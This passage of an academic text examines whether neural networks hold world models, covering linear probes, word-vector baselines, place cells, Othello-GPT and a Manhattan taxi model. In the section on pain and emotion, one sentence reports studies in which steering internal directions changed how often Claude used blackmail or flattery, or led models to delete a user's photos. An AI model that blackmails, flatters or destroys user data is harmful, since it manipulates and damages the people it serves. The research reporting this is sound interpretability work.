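where h picks out one aspect of the output. The position that g reads from the activations must therefore determine that aspect. They illustrate this with a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. When researchers fixed this unit at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive ones. The unit controlled the tone of the text but did not determine each character, so it was a causal world model but not a complete one.

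The governor meets the condition for use, because the arm angle indicates the engine's speed and determines the valve's position. But the spindle already turns in proportion to the engine's speed, so the speed is easy to read from the governor's input, and it is nearly as easy to read from the valve. The arm angle is therefore neither learned nor emergent in Li and colleagues' sense. This is a better reason than any of van Gelder's to think the label "representation" adds little here.

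Li and colleagues do not count a look-up table as a model of noughts and crosses, even if it predicts every position in the game. Real networks tend to satisfy the equations only approximately, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a world model explains part of what a network does, while rules of thumb may explain the rest.

Their definition of "emergent" is narrower than the others. It applies only to structure inside the network, so it excludes a flock, or the early queen moves that strong opponents draw out of CHESS. But experimenters can test each part of it, using a probe as g and interventions to check whether the network uses the structure.

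## What decoding structure from activations shows

The formal definition of a world model relies on a simple function that reads a property, such as a robot's position, from a network's activations. In most experiments this function is a linear probe. To build one that reads the year in which a person died, a researcher gives a language model thousands of names, records a vector of activations h for each, and looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that bring

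ŷ = w · h + b

as close as possible to the true year y. The usual method, ridge regression, minimises

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit the accidents of its training names.

The researcher then scores the probe on names outside the training set:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average year for those names. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose three people died in 1600, 1700 and 1800, and the probe predicts 1650, 1700 and 1750. Its squared errors add up to 5,000, against 20,000 for guessing 1700 every time, so R² is 0.75. For yes-or-no properties, researchers often use the AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random item with the property above a random item without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

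The inference from a good score to a representation needs several steps:

1. A probe predicts a property from a network's activations, including for items outside its training set.
2. The activations therefore carry information about the property in a form that a simple function can read.
3. Nothing simpler than a representation of the property explains why that information is there.
4. The network uses the information as information about that property.
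5. So the network represents the property.

The second step is enough for anyone who counts every information-carrying state as a representation. Showing that a network meets the internal-representation requirement also takes the third and fourth steps, and a good decoding score doesn't establish either of them.

A probe may learn to predict a property during its own training instead of reading it from the model's activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so "cat" might always be category 3 and "run" category 7. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real property than on the random labels.

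This control doesn't test whether the network uses the information. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, cites two studies from 2021 that bear on the fourth premise. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can accurately decode properties a model does not need for its task. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information from models' activations and checked whether behaviour changed, which distinguishes information a model uses from information that can be decoded but isn't used.

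### Places and dates from word associations

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tests the third premise by replacing the language model with something much simpler. The two best-known of the four claims come from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who decoded the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2, a Meta language model. They asked whether such models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and found evidence for the latter. The other two claims, from 2026, concern pain and emotion.

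The simpler model is a static word embedding, which assigns each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name or sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order, and then trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The baseline is fair because language models learn from the same sort of word associations and can do far more with them. Anything a probe can read from the averages is available without processing the sentence, so the probe's scores are a lower bound on what word associations can provide.

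On Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published scores for Llama-2 were 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. The word vectors can predict location through associations with words that don't state coordinates. The farther east a place is, the more similar its name's associations tend to be to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue".

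Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz added a second baseline that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The table compares the two baselines with Llama-2-7B and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on the places and people that have such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) | R² for year of death |
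|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and almost match Llama-2 on dates. The match on places holds only for R², since Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset a lot of accuracy elsewhere. The article vectors also have an advantage over the language models, because Barenholtz supplies the correct article for each name and the data sets come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz accepts this and treats the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough once someone has identified the place or person.

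### Sorting countries and ordering places

A predictor can achieve a high R² without a detailed map. Barenholtz calculated the R² for a predictor that was given only a place's country and always used that country's average location. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For a predictor given only the century of a person's death, the R² rounded to 1.00.

To test for finer structure, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0 on this measure. Llama-2-7B reached 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, and nothing in the table got above 0.14 for the order of deaths within a century. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country or century. Richer word associations could also produce this advantage,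 since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

However, an analysis by Barenholtz suggests that this test understates what the activations contain. Nearly all the variation in coordinates is between countries, so ordering places correctly within a country barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a country label could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. On a slightly larger set of places, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore holds a fair amount of information about where places lie within a country, and most of it is not in the averaged word vectors. Barenholtz found almost no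 comparable information for dates in the same analysis.

Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. All the probes, on both word vectors and language models, did worse than guessing the average location. When whole periods of history were left out of training instead, probes on the language models still scored slightly above zero (0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2), while probes on the word vectors scored below zero. The failure on new continents is some evidence against a single coherent map, which ought to extend to a continent the probe wasn't trained on. But it is weaker evidence than success would have been in favour of one, because a model might have an accurate layout for each region and arrange the regions in a way that no linear formula captures.

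### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a "pain direction" in 25 language models with published weights. They took the average activations for sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and subtracted the average for control sentences about fear, sadness or nothing unpleasant. An independent review found that counting keywords separated the two groups with an AUC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the effect did not come from vocabulary. But averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The models were clearly better at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences. The word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on that test, which suggests they respond partly to intensity.

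Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with a given emotion, without using the emotion's name or any direct synonym. They could then identify the emotion from the model's activations. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions for 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors picked the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of the test stories, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. A direction built only from the vectors for the emotions' names was right for 28 to 33 per cent. Even without the word "desperate", a story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife will contain many words that often appear near that word.

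These comparisons do not apply to the causal findings in the same studies. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions affect how often Claude uses blackmail or flattery, and Tagliabue and colleagues report that models steered along the pain direction chose actions such as deleting a user's photos. A list of word vectors has no behaviour to steer, so it cannot serve as a baseline for such results. Barenholtz also did not test any language model larger than Llama-2-7B, although some of the strongest claims concern much larger models.

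Barenholtz rightly concludes only that good decoding scores do not show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. Gurnee and Tegmark present statistics and real-world structure as alternatives, but if word associations contain a rough map, a network could learn the map from them and then use it. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names suggest. For instance, a story might move a town with a Polish name to Chile. A model that tracks the location should place the town in Chile, whereas the town's fixed vector would still point to Poland.

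### Place cells in networks that never navigate

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they name cells after what they respond to. Grid cells, for example, are active when an animal is at regularly spaced points on the floor. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to track position from velocity, a task called path integration, and grid-like units appeared. They suggested that such units may be a natural way to represent space efficiently. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, likewise interpret grid cells as codes for path integration. But Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like behaviour in networks with non-spatial tasks. They took this as a sign that the code is effective, but it could equally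 mean that the pattern is poor evidence of a spatial function.

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place cells and other spatial cell types in networks for recognising objects in photographs. They used images of a virtual laboratory, taken from 289 points on a square floor, facing 24 directions at each. Many units met criteria neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head-direction cells (which respond when an animal faces a certain way) or border cells (which respond near walls). Linear probes trained on 30 per cent of the locations estimated position, direction and distance to the nearest wall at the others far better than guessing. Networks with random weights also contained such units, and probes worked on them too.

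The team then ranked the units by how well they fitted each criterion, excluded the best ones and trained new probes on the rest. These did almost as well as the original probes, and excluding the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Excluding the units a probe had relied on most reduced performance more, but some decoding was still possible. Luo and colleagues conclude that "spatial" cells are inevitable in complex systems and superfluous to spatial cognition.

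Luo and colleagues' results show that map-like units can appear without training in navigation, or any training at all. The architecture alone doesn't explain this, because photographs taken from neighbouring points look alike, and even a random network tends to turn similar images into similar activations. Much of the spatial order therefore comes from the images. Luo and colleagues mention this continuity, but their baselines make predictions without using the image. A probe on the raw pixels would have shown how much the networks add.

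The claim that the cells are superfluous has less support. Luo and colleagues excluded units only from the probe's input, and their object-recognition network does not navigate, so the experiment could not show whether losing those units would impair navigation. It does show that information about position is spread over many units. One reviewer, in the reviews that the journal *eLife* published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, says that a proper test would disable such units in a network that has to navigate. Other objections are that the study found no grid cells, that real place cells keep working in the dark, and that a "border" unit may just respond to the view of a wall from one angle. The journal judged the findings important but the evidence incomplete.

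Luo and colleagues reply that their networks are a null model, not a model of the brain. They argue that anyone who claims a special role for a type of cell should first show that it goes beyond what a network without a spatial task produces. This demand is reasonable and gives their networks the same role as Barenholtz's word vectors. But it doesn't justify telling neuroscientists that the cells in real brains are superfluous, which would require a comparison with those brains.

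Chance may play a large part in real brains too. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (2025) reports that a simple random process reproduces the arrangement of place fields, the areas where a place cell is active, in both bats and rodents, and infers that the connections to these cells are mostly random. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* similarly argues that dedicated connections shaped by learning cannot easily explain many features of place cells. An animal can still use a code that arose at random, because other brain areas only need to learn which cells are active where.

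### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe does not show that a network lacks the structure. Sion's November 2026 study began with such a failure. Its prompts describe small worlds in which two actions, A and B, each lead along a branch of named states to a reward, and the model has to choose the better action. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it chose correctly in 60 of 60 worlds with short branches and 48 of 60 with longer ones. Sion asked whether the activations just before the model's answer contained the second state on the branch it did not choose.

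The probe had to pick that state from six candidates. Worlds came in pairs that differed on the unchosen branch, and the probe succeeded on a pair only if it was correct for both worlds, so guessing would succeed on about 2.8 per cent of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven simple features of the prompt and the model's choice, with no access to the activations, succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

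Sion had fixed the method in advance and reports the result as a failure, but then tested the probe. It could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly connected with the chosen action. The states had arbitrary labels, and the probe represented each candidate state by a fixed vector for its label, which apparently did not help match the state to the activations. Yet simple linear probes could read the model's choice from its activations with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. The failure is therefore better evidence about the probe than about Gemma.

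Sion next represented each candidate by the model's own activations at the point where it read the label. Success rose to about 69 per cent of pairs, but this was no better as evidence because there were only two states at that depth. A method that could identify the state on the chosen branch could therefore infer the other, and a control that did this succeeded on 82 per cent.

In the final design, the unchosen branch split into a path to a reward and a dead end, and the two swapped places between the worlds of a pair. The model's choice and the candidates' vectors stayed the same, so a decoder that used only these could not score above 50 per cent. Sion also required the probe to pass two tests on the chosen branch first. The probe identified the first state on that branch among twelve candidates 88.6 per cent of the time, and the correct continuation 75.6 per cent of the time. For the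 unchosen branch it scored 52.1 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Even so, Sion does not conclude that Gemma had no representation of the unchosen path. The experiment used one type of probe at one position in the text and could have missed a small effect. When the prompt gave the rules that differed between the worlds before the candidates' labels, accuracy was 70.3 per cent, so some information about the unchosen branch was readable under those conditions. Gemma's skill at the task doesn't settle whether it represented the unchosen path either, because choosing A requires information that A leads to the larger reward, but by the time Gemma answers it may no longer need the names of the states along B.

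How much a failed probe counts against a structure depends on how likely the probe was to find it. The failure multiplies the odds that the structure is absent by

P(failure if absent) / P(failure if present).

Suppose a probe never finds structure that isn't there. If it finds real structure nine times out of ten, a failure multiplies the odds that the structure is absent by ten. If it finds real structure only one time in twenty, a failure multiplies those odds by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence of absence. Tests on information known to be present, like Sion's two, help show which case applies.

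### Where a probe can look

An ordinary probe examines only one of the four places where a structure might be, the activations, and only at the layers and tokens the researcher selects. Examining the weights requires separate classifiers, like those that failed to identify a network's task.

Information in the order of processing is more misleading, because a probe can decode it. If a probe could read which step Cummins's fault-finding program had reached, its output would show that the power is fine whenever the program is checking capacitors. The probe would score perfectly even though no item in the program represents the power supply. Probes can therefore detect inexplicit information, but they cannot distinguish it from an explicit representation.

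A probe can detect the effects of a system's surroundings without having access to them. If strong opponents keep drawing out the queen of Cummins's chess program, a probe on the program's record of the board could learn to predict the early queen move from the positions that precede it. The probe's success might suggest that the program stores a plan to move its queen early, even though the habit depends on the opponents.

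## What interventions on game boards and street maps show

A probe that predicts a network's next move from its activations shows that the two are correlated, but those activations may not cause the move. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about networks using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are associations in observed data, the effects of deliberate changes, and what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

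Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations h in one layer predict refusals. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both h and the refusal, and then changing h could have no effect at all. A researcher can find out by setting h to a chosen value h̃ and comparing

P(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with P(refusal),

where "do" means that the researcher imposed the value.

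If editing a network's internal state h changes its output, then h matters to that output. The evidence is stronger if the researcher predicted the specific change and random edits of the same size rarely produce it. Board games and street maps suit such experiments because their rules determine what the network should do after each edit.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, without the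 rules or any information about which squares were neighbours.

In new games, the trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether the model had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02 per cent.

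They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the internal-representation requirement, was unconvinced. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that a powerful probe might work out the board itself from activations that merely record the moves. The probes with an extra layer did badly on the random network, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because a trained network might keep a cleaner record of the moves.

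Li and colleagues' interventions were better evidence. They chose a position, changed one square to get an altered board B′, and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported B′:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α sets the step size. Later layers can recover the original board from information the edit did not change, so the researchers repeated the edit in several successive layers. If B′ allowed nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves on that list and any legal moves missing from it. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

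Li and colleagues compared their edits with no edit, not with random edits of the same size. But random damage could hardly have had the same effect, because the network usually produced exactly the right set of moves for the edited board. The method also avoids a weakness of the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, where the researchers chose the edit to produce the answer "Rome". Li and colleagues adjusted the activations only until the probe's output matched the new board, and the new moves followed without further adjustment. Nor could the network have recalled the moves for the impossible boards, since no training game contained them.

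### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to say whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. To see why this matters, let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

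c = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t gives their product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot read the colour even if the activations contain both m and t. It can still identify empty squares, about 53 per cent of the total. Guessing the colour of the rest would bring its accuracy to about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that Nanda and colleagues measured for linear probes on black and white.

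The simpler code allowed simpler edits. To change the owner of a disc, the researchers added one fixed vector to the activations in each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, matching the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe is too weak to replay a game from a list of moves, so these results largely answer the objection to the original probes. Mitchell reports trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove them.

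Later work has narrowed the alternatives further. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a baseline for the Othello probes, as averaged word vectors do for claims about geography. The baseline uses who played on each square and how long ago, but it doesn't compute which discs have flipped, so any advantage over it must come from information about flips. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest in the mine-and-yours encoding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout with very similar features, so the learned board is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

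However, Othello-GPT does not seem to depend on its internal board for every move. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first decoded the whole board correctly with the layer where the correct moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. As the game board fills up, every empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. Yet editing the internal board in the second half of the game changed the predicted moves as expected, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough guess early and uses the internal board to refine it.

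### Many local rules

None of this explains how the network computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a group of student researchers, argues that it uses many rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule pushes the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. The rule sometimes gives the wrong result because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on whose discs are there. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

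The group also studied how the network gets from the board to legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and the group found 610 units that each respond almost perfectly to a few patterns for the same move. When they ablated such units in the middle layers, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, while the probability of other moves hardly changed. The effect is specific but small, and the report does not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

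Mitchell compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions without a simple account of their motion. Unlike a more abstract model, rules about A4 and B4 could not adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Readers of the interim report countered with the good point that a program with a neat loop for checking legality also carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If it ran them all at once, it would look like a pile of unrelated rules. Othello-GPT also could not easily use a more elegant method, because it has to process up to 60 moves in eight layers and so cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would.

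The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the board from the rules. The board is a representation by the stricter standards, because the activations carry information about each square and the network uses this information to find legal moves. It is also a coarse-graining of the game so far, since different move sequences that reach the same position share one board. The rules look like procedure. In Cummins's terms, the network executes them, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it represents them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. A bag of heuristics can therefore both produce a representation and use it.

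Othello-GPT may not have even tacit knowledge of the general rule for trapping discs. Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires a single mechanism to operate wherever the rule applies. If different units handle different squares, the network has tacit knowledge of many local rules, and its conformity to the general rule emerges from them. Krakauer and colleagues could fairly count the network's representation of the board as the kind of internal coarse-graining they require, but that representation explains the legal moves only together with rules that the network executes.

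More recent probes do not change this. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave Othello-GPT games containing illegal moves. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and detected whether the player had moved to an occupied square, trapped no discs or moved out of turn. But the board and the move together determine which rule is broken, so the network need not contain a statement of the rules. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for later work.

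### A taxi model with an apparently broken map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but over 99 per cent of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

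Their stricter tests compare whole sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the sequences lead to different states, it should allow different continuations. The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on these tests and the one trained on championship games did badly, although the older tests had shown little difference between them.

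For their main example, they trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The most successful model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million random walks. Its next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy. But its compression score was only 0.50 out of a possible 1.

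Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only where a route required one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. When they forced the taxi to take the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 51 per cent. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

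### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same model and found a faithful map. For each intersection v they computed

u(v) = (average activations at v) − (average activations everywhere).

In layer 18, comparing the activations with these averages identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues had already decoded the taxi's position about as well, so the new evidence came mainly from interventions.

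In one of these, which Beckmann and colleagues call teleportation, they chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. For example, the destination might lie north of X and west of T. They let the taxi drive to X and then changed the activations h in layer 11:

h ← h + αu(T) − βu(X).

If the model uses these vectors to locate the taxi, its next move should be west, although the directions it has received still lead to X. With α and β both at 1.5, the model made the predicted move in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections. In a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

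To test whether the model also encoded streets, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for one intersection, gave the model a direction, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection vectors grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The test used an artificial prompt with averaged activations, and its results could conflict with those of probes that predicted the next intersection. As they trained a smaller model for longer, its top-five score fell from 59 to 32 per cent, while the probes improved from 72 to 83 per cent. They therefore treat a good score on the test as evidence that a model encodes the streets, but not a bad score as evidence that it doesn't. On the original model, such probes found the next intersection 89 per cent of the time, even from intersections outside their training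 set.

To steer the taxi toward its destination, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass rather than the map. The compass is a plane within the activations in which the angle gives the direction of the destination. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi followed the new direction for 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5 per cent of the taxi's moves remained legal, but it reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. Removing a random plane had almost no effect.

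### Why a model with a good map makes illegal moves

The vectors for the 4,516 intersections overlap because nearly all of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so when the model encodes one position, it partly activates others. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360 and another intersection's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.65 to it, the other intersection scores 360 × 0.65 = 234. Noise then has to add just over 126 to make the wrong intersection the stronger of the two. If the true signal weakens, even less noise is enough, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the right one.

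These mistakes are usually harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. When the model slightly misplaces the taxi, the same turns are often still legal. The model also tracks the taxi using its encodings of recent positions, so it can recover within a few moves.

Vafa and colleagues' tests made recovery harder. Destinations in their map test were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go were 50 times as common in the test as in training, and they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already used closer destinations for its own taxi models, so that mistakes would be more likely to come from the map than from the length of the journey.

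The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The model encoded that intersection correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Most of the failures therefore seem to arise later in the journey.

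To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the vector for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success on the detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. In a separate analysis of states just before an illegal move, clearing the noise from the position code reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. On the detour test, random edits of the same size reduced that probability by at most 9 per cent.

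The repairs show that the rest of the model works better when the position signal is strong. But the researchers supplied the true position from outside, so the repairs do not show that the model could have produced that signal itself. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so interference may not be the only problem.

Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map as allowing all valid routes and no others. They were right that the model's behaviour fails this test, and it fails whatever the model represents internally. But they were wrong to infer that its internal map must be incoherent, because a person with an accurate map can also take wrong turns after losing track of where they are.

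### World modelling as something a network does

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a network's world modelling instead of asking whether it has a world model. They use the term for the various abilities by which a network represents its surroundings and uses those representations. Their comparison of Vafa and colleagues' three models supports this approach, because the abilities do not always occur together.

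| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection found by probe | Error when steering the compass | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 74% |

The model trained on shortest paths seems to navigate well without much of an internal map, as long as nothing unusual happens. Ninety-seven per cent of the routes it produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. The table somewhat understates how well it tracks position, since an ordinary linear probe could read its current intersection with about 91 per cent accuracy. But the teleportation edit worked in only 27 per cent of cases, and the model could not handle frequent detours.

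Two smaller models, also trained on random walks, have maps about as accurate as the large model's but misidentify the taxi's intersection less often, in 0.6 and 0.2 per cent of steps compared with 1.5 per cent. The smaller models trained for six passes through the data and the large model for one, which may explain the difference. Still, two networks can represent the same streets about equally well and differ in how reliably they use those representations, so the representations alone don't fully explain the networks' success.

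The proposal still relies on representations. Beckmann and colleagues explain tracking by vectors that stand for places, and steering by an angle that stands for a direction. Studying world modelling mainly replaces one question about representation with several smaller ones, and adds the question of how a network uses each state. The smaller questions are better than the single question "Does it have a world model?" because the evidence supports different answers for streets, position and direction. But they also make the internal-representation requirement harder to apply, since anyone applying it has to say which representations must be responsible for which part of the success.

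### What a successful edit leaves open

An intervention can show that a state affects behaviour without showing what the state does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with zebra finches. When researchers temporarily silence one region of a finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region, the song recovers. Temporary silencing also disturbs connected regions, so its effect does not show what the silenced region itself contributes.

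Networks can also compensate for damage, and much faster. When Li and colleagues edited a square in one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer sometimes changed it back. An edit with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the state. In a mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of the brain. Its activity soon recovered, but not when they silenced both sides. Each side could restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have revealed. If Othello-GPT has both an internal board and a shortcut for the end of the game, researchers may likewise have to disable both to find out what each contributes.

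Several procedures can also fit the same evidence. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and two look for duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 gave the right answer at least 96 per cent of the time. Comparing the networks' internal vectors reduced the ambiguity by separating the networks that sort from those that look for duplicates. But Sun and Toneva warn that even when a proposed algorithm matches a network's internal states, the network may not implement it.

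The teleportation result is ambiguous in this way. We would expect it if the vector u(T) stands for a place, but also if it stands for a list of the intersections one move away. Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from the vectors very accurately, which fits the first description better, but they have not shown that the model uses the coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting such results as a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They add that an intervention supports a conclusion only for the conditions in which it was tested.

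Edits can even produce behaviour that a network would not otherwise show. The taxi model learned from random walks, and its routes wander. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, the routes that ended at the destination averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest route. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations that affects how readily the model stops at its destination. Subtracting this direction at every move cut the average to 1.3 times, although slightly fewer rides ended in the right place. The edit shows that the model's parts can produce short routes under conditions the researchers created, but not that the unedited model was trying to take them.

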